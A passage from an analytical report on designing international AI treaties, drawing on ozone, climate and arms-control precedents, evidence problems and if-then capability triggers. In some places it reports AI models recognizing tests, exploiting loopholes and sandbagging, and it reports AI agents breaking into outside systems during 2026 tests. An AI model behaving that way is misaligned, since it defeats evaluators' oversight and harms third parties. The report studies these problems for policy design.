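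The size of the coalition depends on how expensive new technology is compared with going without energy. Under Harstad's formulas, if states value each period at 90% of the one before and the cost ratio is 10, the largest stable coalition has three members. It has 21 at a ratio of 1 and 39 at slightly below 1. As technology becomes nearly free, the number falls to about 20, because a short treaty would then cost the remaining members too much and they would no longer wait for the missing country. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) found that the effect disappears if countries have a cheap technology they can install quickly, since the hold-up problem then hardly matters.

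A threat of this kind would work on an AI developer only if it believed that the others would sign a short treaty and wait, and if their lack of investment would hurt it. Such harm is plausible when the investment is in safety research that everyone shares, but not when the developer would be happy to see its rivals badly prepared.

The trade-off between broad, shallow, short agreements and narrow, deep, long ones came up earlier. In *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, Luca Colombo, Paola Labrecciosa and Ngo Van Long define depth as the weight that members must give to each other's welfare, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as their own). Suppose a contribution costs three times what the contributor gets back from it. Contributing then becomes worthwhile with three members if the weight is 1, nine if it is ¼ (because 1 + 8 × ¼ = 3), and 21 if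 it is 1/10. As in Kolstad and Ulph's model, the stable coalition is the smallest one that will act, so a shallow agreement has more members.

If the game has a known end, contributions have less time to produce benefits as that end approaches. More members are then needed to justify contributing, so the coalition grows until even all the countries together are too few, and it dissolves. This happens sooner when the weight is low, which is why the shallow agreements are also short. In this model, growing membership is a sign that the reason to contribute is weakening.

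The comparison also makes shallow agreements look more effective than they would probably be. Contributions in the model have a maximum, and each unit costs the same, so members contribute either everything or nothing. A member that gives others a weight of ¼ therefore contributes as much as one that gives them a weight of 1. A shallow AI agreement would more likely require less of each member, such as reporting large training runs without limiting them. It might attract many members, but the model gives no reason to expect it to outperform a strict agreement among a few.

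### How the ozone limits tightened

Governments have tightened a treaty several times as the evidence grew, most successfully to protect the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers, break down ozone. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research and monitoring but accepted no limits on these chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring.

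Governments added limits in September 1987 with the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, before scientists had agreed on what was causing the Antarctic ozone losses. Governments revised the protocol in London and again in Copenhagen. The percentages below are the share of its 1986 consumption that a developed country was still allowed.

| Meeting | CFCs in the original protocol | Halons | Other substances |
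|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, March 1985 | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Montreal, September 1987 | 100% from mid-1989, 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | 100% from 1992 | No limit |
| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, none from 2000 | 50% from 1995, none from 2000 | Carbon tetrachloride to end by 2000, methyl chloroform by 2005 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 25% from 1994, none from 1996 | None from 1994 | Both solvents to end by 1996, HCFCs (a CFC substitute) by 2030; freeze on methyl bromide from 1995 |

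Within about five years, a plan to halve CFC use by 1998 had become a plan to end it by 1996. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years to comply.

The protocol requires its members to review the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review. The panels cover the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. Panels that the negotiators had set up themselves therefore gave them estimates of the danger and of what they could do about it.

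They could then change the treaty in two ways. An adjustment changes the amounts or dates for a chemical that the treaty already covers. Under the text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, adjustments bind all parties and normally take effect six months after the official notice. The parties must try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority can decide as a last resort. The original text also required that majority to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

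Adjustments came into force much faster than amendments. The London adjustments took effect in March 1991, about eight months after the meeting, but the London amendment did not have enough ratifications to take effect until August 1992. The Copenhagen adjustments took ten months and the amendment nineteen. *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997), the official notice of a later revision, gives 5 June 1998 as the date when changes agreed the previous September took effect.

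A government that ratified the protocol agreed in advance that it could be outvoted on how fast it had to phase out a chemical. States rarely accept this. They may have done so here because the power covered only listed chemicals and because, in practice, the parties settled adjustments by consensus.

The drafters also used a default that resembles Harstad's proposal. Under the original text, as published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1990), the cut to 50% would apply unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, voted against it. A government that opposed the stricter limit therefore needed a large majority to stop it, whereas a minority could have blocked the cut if it had required a vote of approval.

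UNEP's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) also restricts trade with non-members. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and, after the London revision, stopped exporting CFCs to them in 1993. A country outside the treaty could therefore lose suppliers and customers, and these losses grew as more countries joined.

### What else made the ozone treaty work

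Between 1987 and 1992, new evidence suggested that ozone depletion was more severe than previously thought, yet the ozone treaty gained members. In Kolstad and Ulph's model, bad news reduces membership because a smaller group then has enough reason to act. But some countries had enough reason to cut ozone-depleting chemicals alone. An American government study estimated that even unilateral cuts would bring the United States benefits worth many times their cost, mainly by preventing skin cancer. In the model's terms, the harm to such a country from its own pollution exceeded the benefit of polluting (γ was above 1), so the largest consumers of these chemicals had little incentive to free-ride.

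Substitutes were also on the way. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses far beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The large producers were well placed to sell the replacements, so a ban on CFCs threatened them less than it might have. Poorer countries had less to gain, and in London the richer countries set up a fund to pay the poorer countries' extra costs. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

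AI shares some of these features. Few companies can train the most capable models or make the chips needed to train them, so a coalition could restrict trade in chips much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs. But the most capable AI has no substitute. A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, whereas a government that wants the most capable AI for its armed forces or economy will not be satisfied with a less capable one. It is also unclear whether any leading state believes restraint would benefit it even if no other state joined.

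### Revision without a vote

Climate negotiators have tried both fixed periods and repeated pledges. The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits for 2008 to 2012 and then for 2013 to 2020. By Harstad's count, only 37 countries accepted them, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it found compliance expensive. Under the Paris Agreement, nearly every country submits its own target and updates it every five years. Each new target is supposed to go further than the last, but other members cannot set or tighten it.

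Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that pledges under the Paris Agreement were due in February 2025 and that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September. The United States has left the agreement, rejoined and left again. The deadline gives governments a regular occasion to reconsider, and a country can raise its target without anyone's consent. But each government decides separately whether the evidence justifies a change. Under the ozone treaty, once enough governments were persuaded at one meeting, their decision bound the rest.

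Pledges would be easier to agree on for AI, as they were for climate. They would work well if the parties were willing to act and needed only to compare plans, but badly if each side expected the other to set itself a lenient limit.

### Using the exit

A withdrawal clause is the bluntest way to allow for new information. Finke surveyed the clauses in several arms control treaties and found none that named conditions under which the whole treaty would no longer be necessary. Most deal with a single state that wants to leave. That state usually has to claim that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests", and it judges for itself whether they have.

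| Treaty | Duration | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone |
| NPT, 1968 | 25 years, then unlimited | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and again in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
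| START, 1991 | 15 years | 6 months | Nobody withdrew, and it expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |

(Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months and says at one point that Japan gave notice after 24 years. The text of the NPT says three months, and Japan gave notice after almost 13 years.)

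The Washington treaty limited the size, guns and total tonnage of battleships held by Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. It allowed the American and British fleets to each be about two-thirds larger than Japan's, which Japanese naval leaders increasingly resented. When Japan gave two years' notice to end the treaty, the others had time to negotiate, but Japan walked out of the talks on a new treaty in January 1936. One country's notice ended the treaty for all five, so none remained bound while a rival built freely.

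In 1993, North Korea halted its first withdrawal from the NPT one day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Many members do not accept that this withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, while the treaty continued to bind its other members.

The United States followed the rules when it left the ABM Treaty, which restricted defenses against long-range missiles. President Bush said the treaty hindered efforts to develop defenses against terrorists and rogue states. Russia called the decision a mistake, and after it took effect declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty on warheads that had never come into force. Yet the open withdrawal did not prevent cooperation on another treaty, as the two governments signed a new agreement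 on nuclear warheads during the six-month notice period.

Russia suspended its participation in New START instead of using the treaty's withdrawal clause. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and Russia accused the United States of violating it. Inspections had already stopped during the pandemic and did not resume. A dissatisfied state that doesn't want to be blamed for ending a treaty may prefer suspension, and a long notice period for withdrawal makes it more tempting.

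These cases suggest that a withdrawal clause rarely causes a departure, since the governments that left had strong reasons of their own. The clause mainly affects how much warning the others receive. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI treaty, which is at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements he cites for comparison, so most of them require more.

Notice is of little use if a state cheats. In a simple repeated game, Harstad finds that members keep to the most effective level of effort only if they value the next period at least half as much as the present one. A cheat benefits from the others' efforts for one period without contributing, then loses all cooperation. If the others may fail to detect cheating, or forgive it quickly, the treaty has to require less effort. With AI, a period of undetected cheating might give a state a lead large enough to make the later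 loss of cooperation unimportant.

### Revising a treaty at the speed of AI

The four ozone meetings were 30, 33 and 29 months apart. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic published estimates in May and June 2026 that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow roughly 150-fold in 29 months and 300-fold in 33. If models could complete ten-minute tasks at one meeting, they would be able to complete tasks of 25 to 50 hours by the next.

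This comparison is rough because danger does not necessarily grow in proportion to how long a system can work, the trend may not last, and METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tests. But even a much slower trend would be hard to keep up with using the ozone procedures. Finke similarly contrasts AI with ozone depletion, which was slow and roughly linear, and concludes that an AI treaty could not follow Vienna in doing research first and adding limits later.

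Even the fast track for ozone would be slow for AI. The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that votes on it, and the change normally takes effect six months after the official notice. The process therefore takes a year at best, during which the length of tasks AI can complete would double three times, for example from one hour to eight. Because the parties meet annually, evidence that just misses the deadline for proposals can take nearly two years to change a limit, and by then task length would have grown about 64-fold. A treaty with a two-year term would have the same problem even if its members renewed it on time.

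The six months after the vote are the easiest part to shorten, because the ozone text already allows the parties to choose a different date. The wait before the vote is harder to shorten because governments use it to consult their industries and each other. A state that had to vote on a new AI limit within two weeks might reasonably refuse.

The alternative is to settle more of the change in advance. Harstad shows that countries can safely commit for an unlimited time if the treaty's limits move automatically with whatever the countries are uncertain about, provided everyone can verify it. For example, an AI limit could move with a published measure of how efficiently developers train models. The parties wouldn't have to negotiate each step, but they would have to agree on the measure, and developers would have an incentive to manipulate it. A fixed schedule is simpler, but it would keep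 pace only if it turned out to be about right. The limit could tighten every few months, with each step taking effect unless a large majority voted to stop it, as with the ozone treaty's cut to 50%.

Somebody would still have to decide how to respond to unexpected evidence. Members could give a small technical body the power to tighten a limit at once for, say, 90 days, after which the change would lapse unless the members voted to keep it. A false alarm would delay developers by up to three months. The leading state would have the most to lose from a sudden stop, so it would probably want a say in who sat on the body. Loosening a limit could safely take longer, because a developer can still use permission that arrives a few months late, while a model released too early may be impossible to recall.

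## How evidence of AI danger reaches negotiators

A technical body that can immediately tighten an AI limit needs evidence to act on. In Kolstad and Ulph's model, every country learns exactly how severe the harm is, at the same time and at no cost. The players in Hurlstone's experiments got their early warnings from researchers who had no stake in the game. Governments negotiating over AI, however, will get much of their evidence from companies that profit from the systems, and some of it from accidents.

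### Finding out by taking the risk

Somebody has to build an AI system to find out what it can do, and release it to find out what people will do with it, whereas scientists could measure the ozone layer without damaging it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review commissioned by governments, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be afterwards. It cites a study in which language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored similarly to more reliable models on standard tests.

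Some tests are risky in themselves. Checking whether a model can help make a weapon may require asking it to do part of the work.

Safe use is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose each use of a model carries the same small, independent risk of disaster. It takes about three million uses without a disaster to be 95% confident that the risk is below one in a million. But if the risk is one in a million, that many uses have a 95% chance of causing at least one disaster. The same holds at any level of risk, so using a model enough to rule out a danger would probably cause the disaster if the danger were real. Economists have modeled how quickly to adopt a technology under these conditions, but no pace of adoption removes the problem if a single disaster is unacceptable.

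### Who holds the results

Developers know what data they used, what went wrong in training and how a model did on their internal tests. They keep much of this private, sometimes for good reasons such as security. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers also have internal systems that are more capable than anything they sell.

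Governments have far less money than the major AI laboratories to spend on checking for danger. In 2023, Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The major laboratories spend more than that in a week, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House.

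A rival government also has to consider why a company is warning it. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that a new capability is dangerous, and an American developer then announces that it is. The officials would expect this announcement 90% of the time if the danger were real, but 60% of the time if it weren't, because a warning might persuade China to slow down. The announcement should then raise their estimate only to 27%. If it came from a source that was just as likely to report a real danger but gave a false alarm only 10% of the time when there was none, their estimate should rise to 69%.

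A developer would be more convincing if it gave up money, for example by withdrawing a profitable model. Even then, a rival might suspect that the developer was still using the model internally.

The two governments could therefore draw different conclusions from the same announcement about whether a system had crossed an agreed threshold. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, warn that such disagreement can block joint action. They add that developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm that one has been crossed.

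### When the tests run out

METR's measure of task length, described earlier, depends on having enough long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. In September, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The parties to a treaty with a 40-hour threshold would have no reliable way to tell which models had reached it.

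Results below 16 hours are uncertain too, partly because METR doesn't know exactly how long its tasks take people. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the leading models' figures by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. A model measured at 10 hours might therefore really be at 7, or even 4. If task length doubles every four months, the difference between 4 and 10 hours is a little over five months of progress, and two governments could spend longer than that disputing the result.

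The length of task a model can complete also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) notes that models manage tasks 40 to 100 times shorter when they have to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A model that can do ten hours of programming might manage only 6 to 15 minutes of such work. Negotiators who choose the tasks therefore also choose how strict the threshold will be.

Tests of every length have another weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that models have been able to distinguish tests from real use, and to exploit loopholes in tests, more often than before. In some experiments, models performed below their ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

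A reassuring test result is weaker evidence when models can recognize the test and underperform. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and a test detects the capability in nine out of ten models that have it, with no false alarms. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. But if half of the dangerous models recognize the test and underperform, the chance falls only to about 12%. An alarming result is still equally strong evidence, because a model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can. Tests may therefore continue to reveal danger for some time after they can no longer establish safety.

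### Acting early or waiting

AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect, so governments must choose whether to act before the evidence is conclusive. Bengio and colleagues call this choice the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work or do harm, and then find them hard to remove. Waiting may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they do not say which mistake is worse.

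Governments can err by acting too early or too late. Several adopted compute thresholds before developers found that they could also improve a model by giving it more computing power each time it answers a question, which may make those thresholds less effective. But a government that waits can't undo the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. A bad rule is usually easier to reverse, which is a reason to lean towards acting early when the harm could be very large.

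In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out the possibility that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They did this without waiting for proof that the models were dangerous. Adding safeguards was much easier than cancelling the releases, and it is unlikely that all of the developers would have cancelled on the same evidence.

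Governments can also start with measures that produce evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that jurisdictions including China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, disclosure rules, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. These measures are worth having whether the danger turns out to be large or small.

The dilemma rests on the assumption that waiting brings better evidence, which is doubtful for AI. Testing before release has become harder as models have improved. If that continues, a government that waits a year may face more powerful systems and know less about them than it knows about today's. Kolstad and Ulph's cases would then omit an important possibility, that the parties can learn the truth only from the harm itself.

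### When accidents led to treaties

Past disasters have had very mixed results in bringing governments to an agreement. Many people who work on AI policy still expect a warning shot, a lesser harm that reveals a larger danger, to do so for AI.

| Event | Harm across borders | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | None | Voluntary safety reviews, no treaty |
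| Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | A danger to every country | Montreal Protocol in 1987 |
| Chernobyl reactor accident, 1986 | Fallout across much of Europe | Two conventions within five months |
| SARS outbreak, 2003 | Infections in more than 20 countries | Revised health regulations in 2005 |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Bank failures in many economies | New capital rules and a new oversight board |
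| Fukushima reactor accident, 2011 | Slight | Non-binding action plan |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | Computers in about 100 countries | Very little |
| COVID-19 pandemic, from 2019 | Worldwide | Pandemic Agreement in 2025, without the United States |

The events that led to agreements generally had a clear cause and did harm in several countries. Usually, governments already had an international body they trusted, experts had worked out a remedy, and the leading governments had no strong reason to resist.

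Chernobyl had most of these advantages. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had admitted to an accident. The Soviet Union and its Western rivals were all members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty. Even so, one of the two quick conventions only requires states to report nuclear accidents, and the other only provides for help afterwards. States did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it has no penalties.

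A smaller accident can still lead to an institution that serves as a model after a larger one. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an organization to inspect each other's plants. Operators around the world modeled a similar organization on it after Chernobyl.

Wilkinson and colleagues studied the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, and listed similar favorable conditions. They emphasize equal harm to all the major powers, since a country that suffers less may see an advantage in the crisis or blame the others. With so few cases, it is easy to find conditions that fit the outcomes after the fact. Fukushima had a clear cause and involved the same agency as Chernobyl, yet it led to no new treaty. Perhaps governments thought the existing conventions were enough, or cared less because most of the harm stayed in Japan.

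### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests. These incidents show that tests meant to measure an AI system's capabilities can themselves harm third parties.

By early December, governments had had nearly as long to respond as they took to agree on the two Chernobyl conventions. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit between Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement. The two countries did agree on the incident channel described earlier, but neither the channel nor the appeals at the UN limited what developers may build or how they may test agents.

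The break-ins may not have caused even these steps, since governments had other reasons to talk. The comparison with Chernobyl is slightly less discouraging than it looks, because the first agreement after Chernobyl was also about warnings. But the Chernobyl conventions were binding and open to every state, while the US-China channel is voluntary and bilateral.

The conditions from earlier cases help explain the weak response. The companies admitted what had happened, so the immediate cause was fairly clear. But the known damage fell on a few organizations rather than on every major power, and no international AI agency had the standing that the IAEA had in 1986. The incidents were also open to interpretation. An agent that breaks out of a hacking test may be an early sign that developers are losing control of their systems, or it may show only that somebody set up the test badly. A government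 that didn't want limits could choose the second explanation without denying any of the facts.

### Would a crisis help?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on international AI rules may become possible only after a crisis. The United States and China both put national advantage first, and companies have more money and knowledge than the agencies that would regulate them. A crisis could make the consequences of inaction so serious that governments would temporarily set aside their objections. Wilkinson and colleagues do not treat a crisis as desirable, and most of their advice is about what to prepare beforehand.

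Its best example is the financial crisis. Regulators now score the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure would do, and a bank whose score passes a set level automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. So governments did agree on thresholds with automatic consequences after a disaster. They could do so because central banks, finance ministries and the G20 were already working together and the major economies had all suffered. Poorer countries had also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

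WannaCry is a weaker example. The malicious program locked more than 200,000 computers within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganized its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. Wilkinson and colleagues say the attack helped clarify that hospitals are off limits, although UN experts had developed norms for behavior in cyberspace by 2015, two years before the attack.

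A crisis can also set governments against each other, as COVID-19 did. They disputed where the virus came from, blamed one another and competed for vaccines, while the World Health Organization had no power to enforce a common response. An AI disaster could easily divide them too. If an AI agent disabled part of the American power grid, officials might accuse China long before investigators could establish whether a government, a criminal group or a malfunction was responsible.

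Rules written in a hurry also tend to be designed for the last disaster. Mengesha and colleagues describe how the United States based a list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and so neglected other threats. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain did not prepare for a disease that people without symptoms could spread. After a large AI cyberattack, governments might similarly agree on a strict threshold for hacking and do nothing about biological risks.

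Wilkinson and colleagues accept that a crisis may lead to bad rules if governments are unprepared. They recommend drafting agreements in advance, in parts that governments could combine to suit the crisis. Their precedent is the 2016 amendment to the ozone treaty, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs. An American-led draft had existed for years before enough governments were ready to agree. A draft would save time in an AI crisis too, but it could not settle a disagreement about what had happened. It also would not help much if the first convincing evidence were an irreversible catastrophe.

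Mengesha and colleagues suggest preparing for many kinds of crisis without first agreeing on which is most likely. In their pilot study, the abilities to mobilize government institutions and to act jointly with other countries both ranked near the top under most of the priorities a government might have. The ranking is tentative because they assessed only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, but neither ability is likely to be useless.

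### Findings that rivals might accept

The ozone negotiators relied on expert panels they had set up themselves. Several institutions could do similar work for AI, but so far there is little evidence that both leading powers will accept their findings.

The UN has created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. When the General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, China voted in favor and the United States voted against. The US government would find it easy to ignore an unwelcome finding, even a correct one, from a panel it had opposed.

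The *International AI Safety Report* has a similar gap, since the countries it names as having nominated its expert advisers include China but not the United States. American researchers did help to write it, though, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the companies that reviewed it. American and Chinese scientists have also met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Wilkinson and colleagues credit with building some consensus on red lines. Neither government has to act on what these scientists say.

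AI security institutes are closer to the evidence. Some have access to models through agreements with developers, and institutes have tested models together. Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving the institutes a formal role in responding to a crisis. But China was not a founding member of the institutes' international network in 2024, and Beijing might treat a finding by the British or American institute as a competitive move.

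Another proposal is to place outside evaluators inside the companies, where they can see more than a finished model. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Such evaluators could make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result. They would be less convincing to a foreign government that had no say in choosing them, and it is hard to imagine an American laboratory admitting Chinese inspectors, or a Chinese laboratory admitting American ones. Wilkinson and colleagues say that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

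A channel for reporting AI incidents could let each side learn from the other's accidents. But a government will be reluctant to report a failure that embarrasses it or reveals a secret capability, and the other side can't tell whether silence means nothing has happened. The Soviet Union couldn't keep the Chernobyl accident secret because radiation reached Sweden, whereas an AI accident inside a data center might leave no trace abroad.

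New evidence can divide rivals who had agreed on the science. In the summer of 1958, experts including American, British and Soviet scientists agreed in Geneva on a network of stations to detect nuclear tests. A few months later, the United States presented data from its own underground explosions suggesting that small tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Soviet side suspected a pretext and refused to reopen the findings. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where detection was easier, but not underground.

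Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing on a testing method before either side has a result to defend. Each government could then run the same tests on its own models and on any that the other side's companies had released. The tests would not cover systems that a company kept to itself, but each government could check some of the evidence without trusting its rival.

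## AI obligations triggered by evidence

If two governments agree on a test before either has a result to defend, they can also agree on what each must do when a model reaches a certain score. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, gives the general form of this kind of "if-then commitment": if an AI model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay releasing or developing the model until those safeguards are ready. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure customers could not easily get such help from it.

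Karnofsky sees these commitments as a compromise between people who expect a dangerous capability soon and people who doubt it will ever appear. The first group expects safeguards in time, while the second expects to pay for little more than testing. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* notes that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended such commitments in the journal *Science* in 2024. Transformer compared them to a later proposal for a public blueprint that would match possible findings about AI to policy responses in advance.

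### Agreeing without agreeing on the odds

Suppose two governments would each lose 10 by holding back AI development for some years. Restraint is worth 30 to each if a dangerous capability appears in that time, and nothing otherwise. One government thinks the chance of it appearing is 60%, and the other thinks it is 5%.

If both governments had to hold back from today, the worried one would expect to gain 8 (0.6 × 30 − 10), but the skeptical one would expect to lose 8.5 and would refuse. If they have to hold back only once the capability appears, they give up 10 only when restraint brings 30, a net gain of 20. The worried government then expects to gain 12 (0.6 × 20) and the skeptical one 1 (0.05 × 20), so both can sign without changing their estimates of the odds.

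This assumes a perfect test. If the test gives a false alarm in one harmless case out of five, the skeptical government expects to lose 0.9 and refuses again. If it instead misses half of the real dangers, the worried government's expected gain falls to 6, less than it would get from holding back now. The two governments will therefore argue about the test even if they agree on everything else, because the skeptical one mainly fears false alarms and the worried one mainly fears misses.

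For an obligation triggered by evidence to work, the parties must also define the trigger now, before anyone has seen a system that meets it, and notice in time when a system does. The safeguards must exist by then. Whoever reaches the trigger must keep the promise even though that is when they would gain most from breaking it.

The obligation also falls on the leader first. If the leader is six months ahead and the safeguards take nine months to build, its rival reaches the same trigger three months before either may continue. The leader loses its whole advantage, even if the rival keeps the agreement. A government that is sure it will reach the trigger first therefore has a reason to ask for a high one.

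### From acceptable risk to a test

A trigger needs some justification, or the parties will choose the level that suits them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes deriving capability thresholds from a risk threshold, as some other industries derive their safety rules. American aviation rules, for instance, allow at most one chance in a billion per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

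The following example illustrates the steps with invented numbers. A government first decides how much risk it will accept. Suppose it allows an AI model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills a thousand people.

It then needs a risk model, which traces how a capability could lead to that harm. Suppose 20 people a year would attempt such an attack with the model's help. The model then exceeds the limit if it adds more than one in 200,000 to each person's chance of success. Experts might estimate that guidance through seven of the ten steps in making a pathogen adds one in 500,000, and that guidance through eight adds one in 100,000. Only the second figure is above one in 200,000, so the capability threshold is eight steps.

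Volunteers testing the model can't make a real pathogen, but they could attempt the same steps with a harmless substitute that is about as difficult to handle. Because a test may miss some of what the model can do, the developer might have to act once volunteers complete six steps with the model's help. The Carnegie Endowment primer calls this safety margin a buffer.

The response must bring the risk back within the limit. At eight steps, safeguards would be just enough if they stopped half of would-be attackers from getting help. But anyone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so the developer also needs strong security.

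The estimate of 20 attackers is probably the least reliable number in this calculation. If 200 people a year would try, a model that covers seven steps already adds one chance in 2,500, four times the limit. Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates for AI too unreliable to settle a decision, so they recommend using them to help set capability thresholds and then relying mainly on those thresholds. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster and neglected how likely it was to do so.

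Even a rough risk threshold puts different dangers in the same units, so a company can see if it is spending heavily on one and neglecting another that is just as bad. If the company states its limit in advance, it also can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, though it still has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different stages of an attack, which makes it harder to influence the overall estimate.

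Other industries' limits vary too widely to help much in choosing the number. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits in one survey ranged from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. Negotiators would also have to say whether the limit applies to each model or to all models combined. If a government meant to allow a total added risk of one in 10,000 per year but applied that limit to each model, ten developers, each with one model just within it, would together add a risk of about one in 1,000 per year.

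### What a trigger has to specify

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes six triggers, which he calls tripwires. (He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

| Danger | What the AI would have to do | A demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chemical or biological weapons | Advise a college-educated person with no relevant expertise as well as a human expert could | Novices attempt a harmless task of similar difficulty |
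| Advanced chemical or biological weapons | Raise moderately funded state programs to the level of a top expert team in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt harmless tasks that usually need the best experts |
| Cyber operations | Raise a moderately funded state program to the level of the leading intelligence services | Professionals use the AI to attack organizations that have consented |
| Software vulnerabilities | Dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new ones | Researchers measure how much faster they work with it |
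| Persuasion | Dramatically increase the number of people persuaded per dollar | Volunteers see either AI or traditional campaigning, chosen at random |
| AI research | Do all the work of a top company's research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speed up progress compared with 2022–2024 | The AI attempts real research tasks, and developers track the pace of progress |

The better entries state who gets the AI's help, what they could do without it and what they could do with it. Company policies in 2024 often left out these details. Google's threshold, for example, referred to "significantly enabling a non-expert", which two evaluators could interpret very differently. But "dramatically" is also open to interpretation until someone attaches a number to it.

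Karnofsky also wants a trigger to be worth the burden it imposes. The danger should have a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion, even after society has reacted. AI-assisted fraud might fail this test, because banks would improve their defenses after the first losses. The safeguards should also be hard to build, since developers can adopt easy ones at once without a trigger.

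He uses the term "limit evals" for the hardest tests that anyone could run within about a year. A model that does badly on easier tests is probably far from the trigger. But if a model does well on a limit eval, there is no practical way left to show that it is safe, and he argues that its developer should then assume a strong possibility that it has the capability. This gives negotiators a rule for handling ambiguous results.

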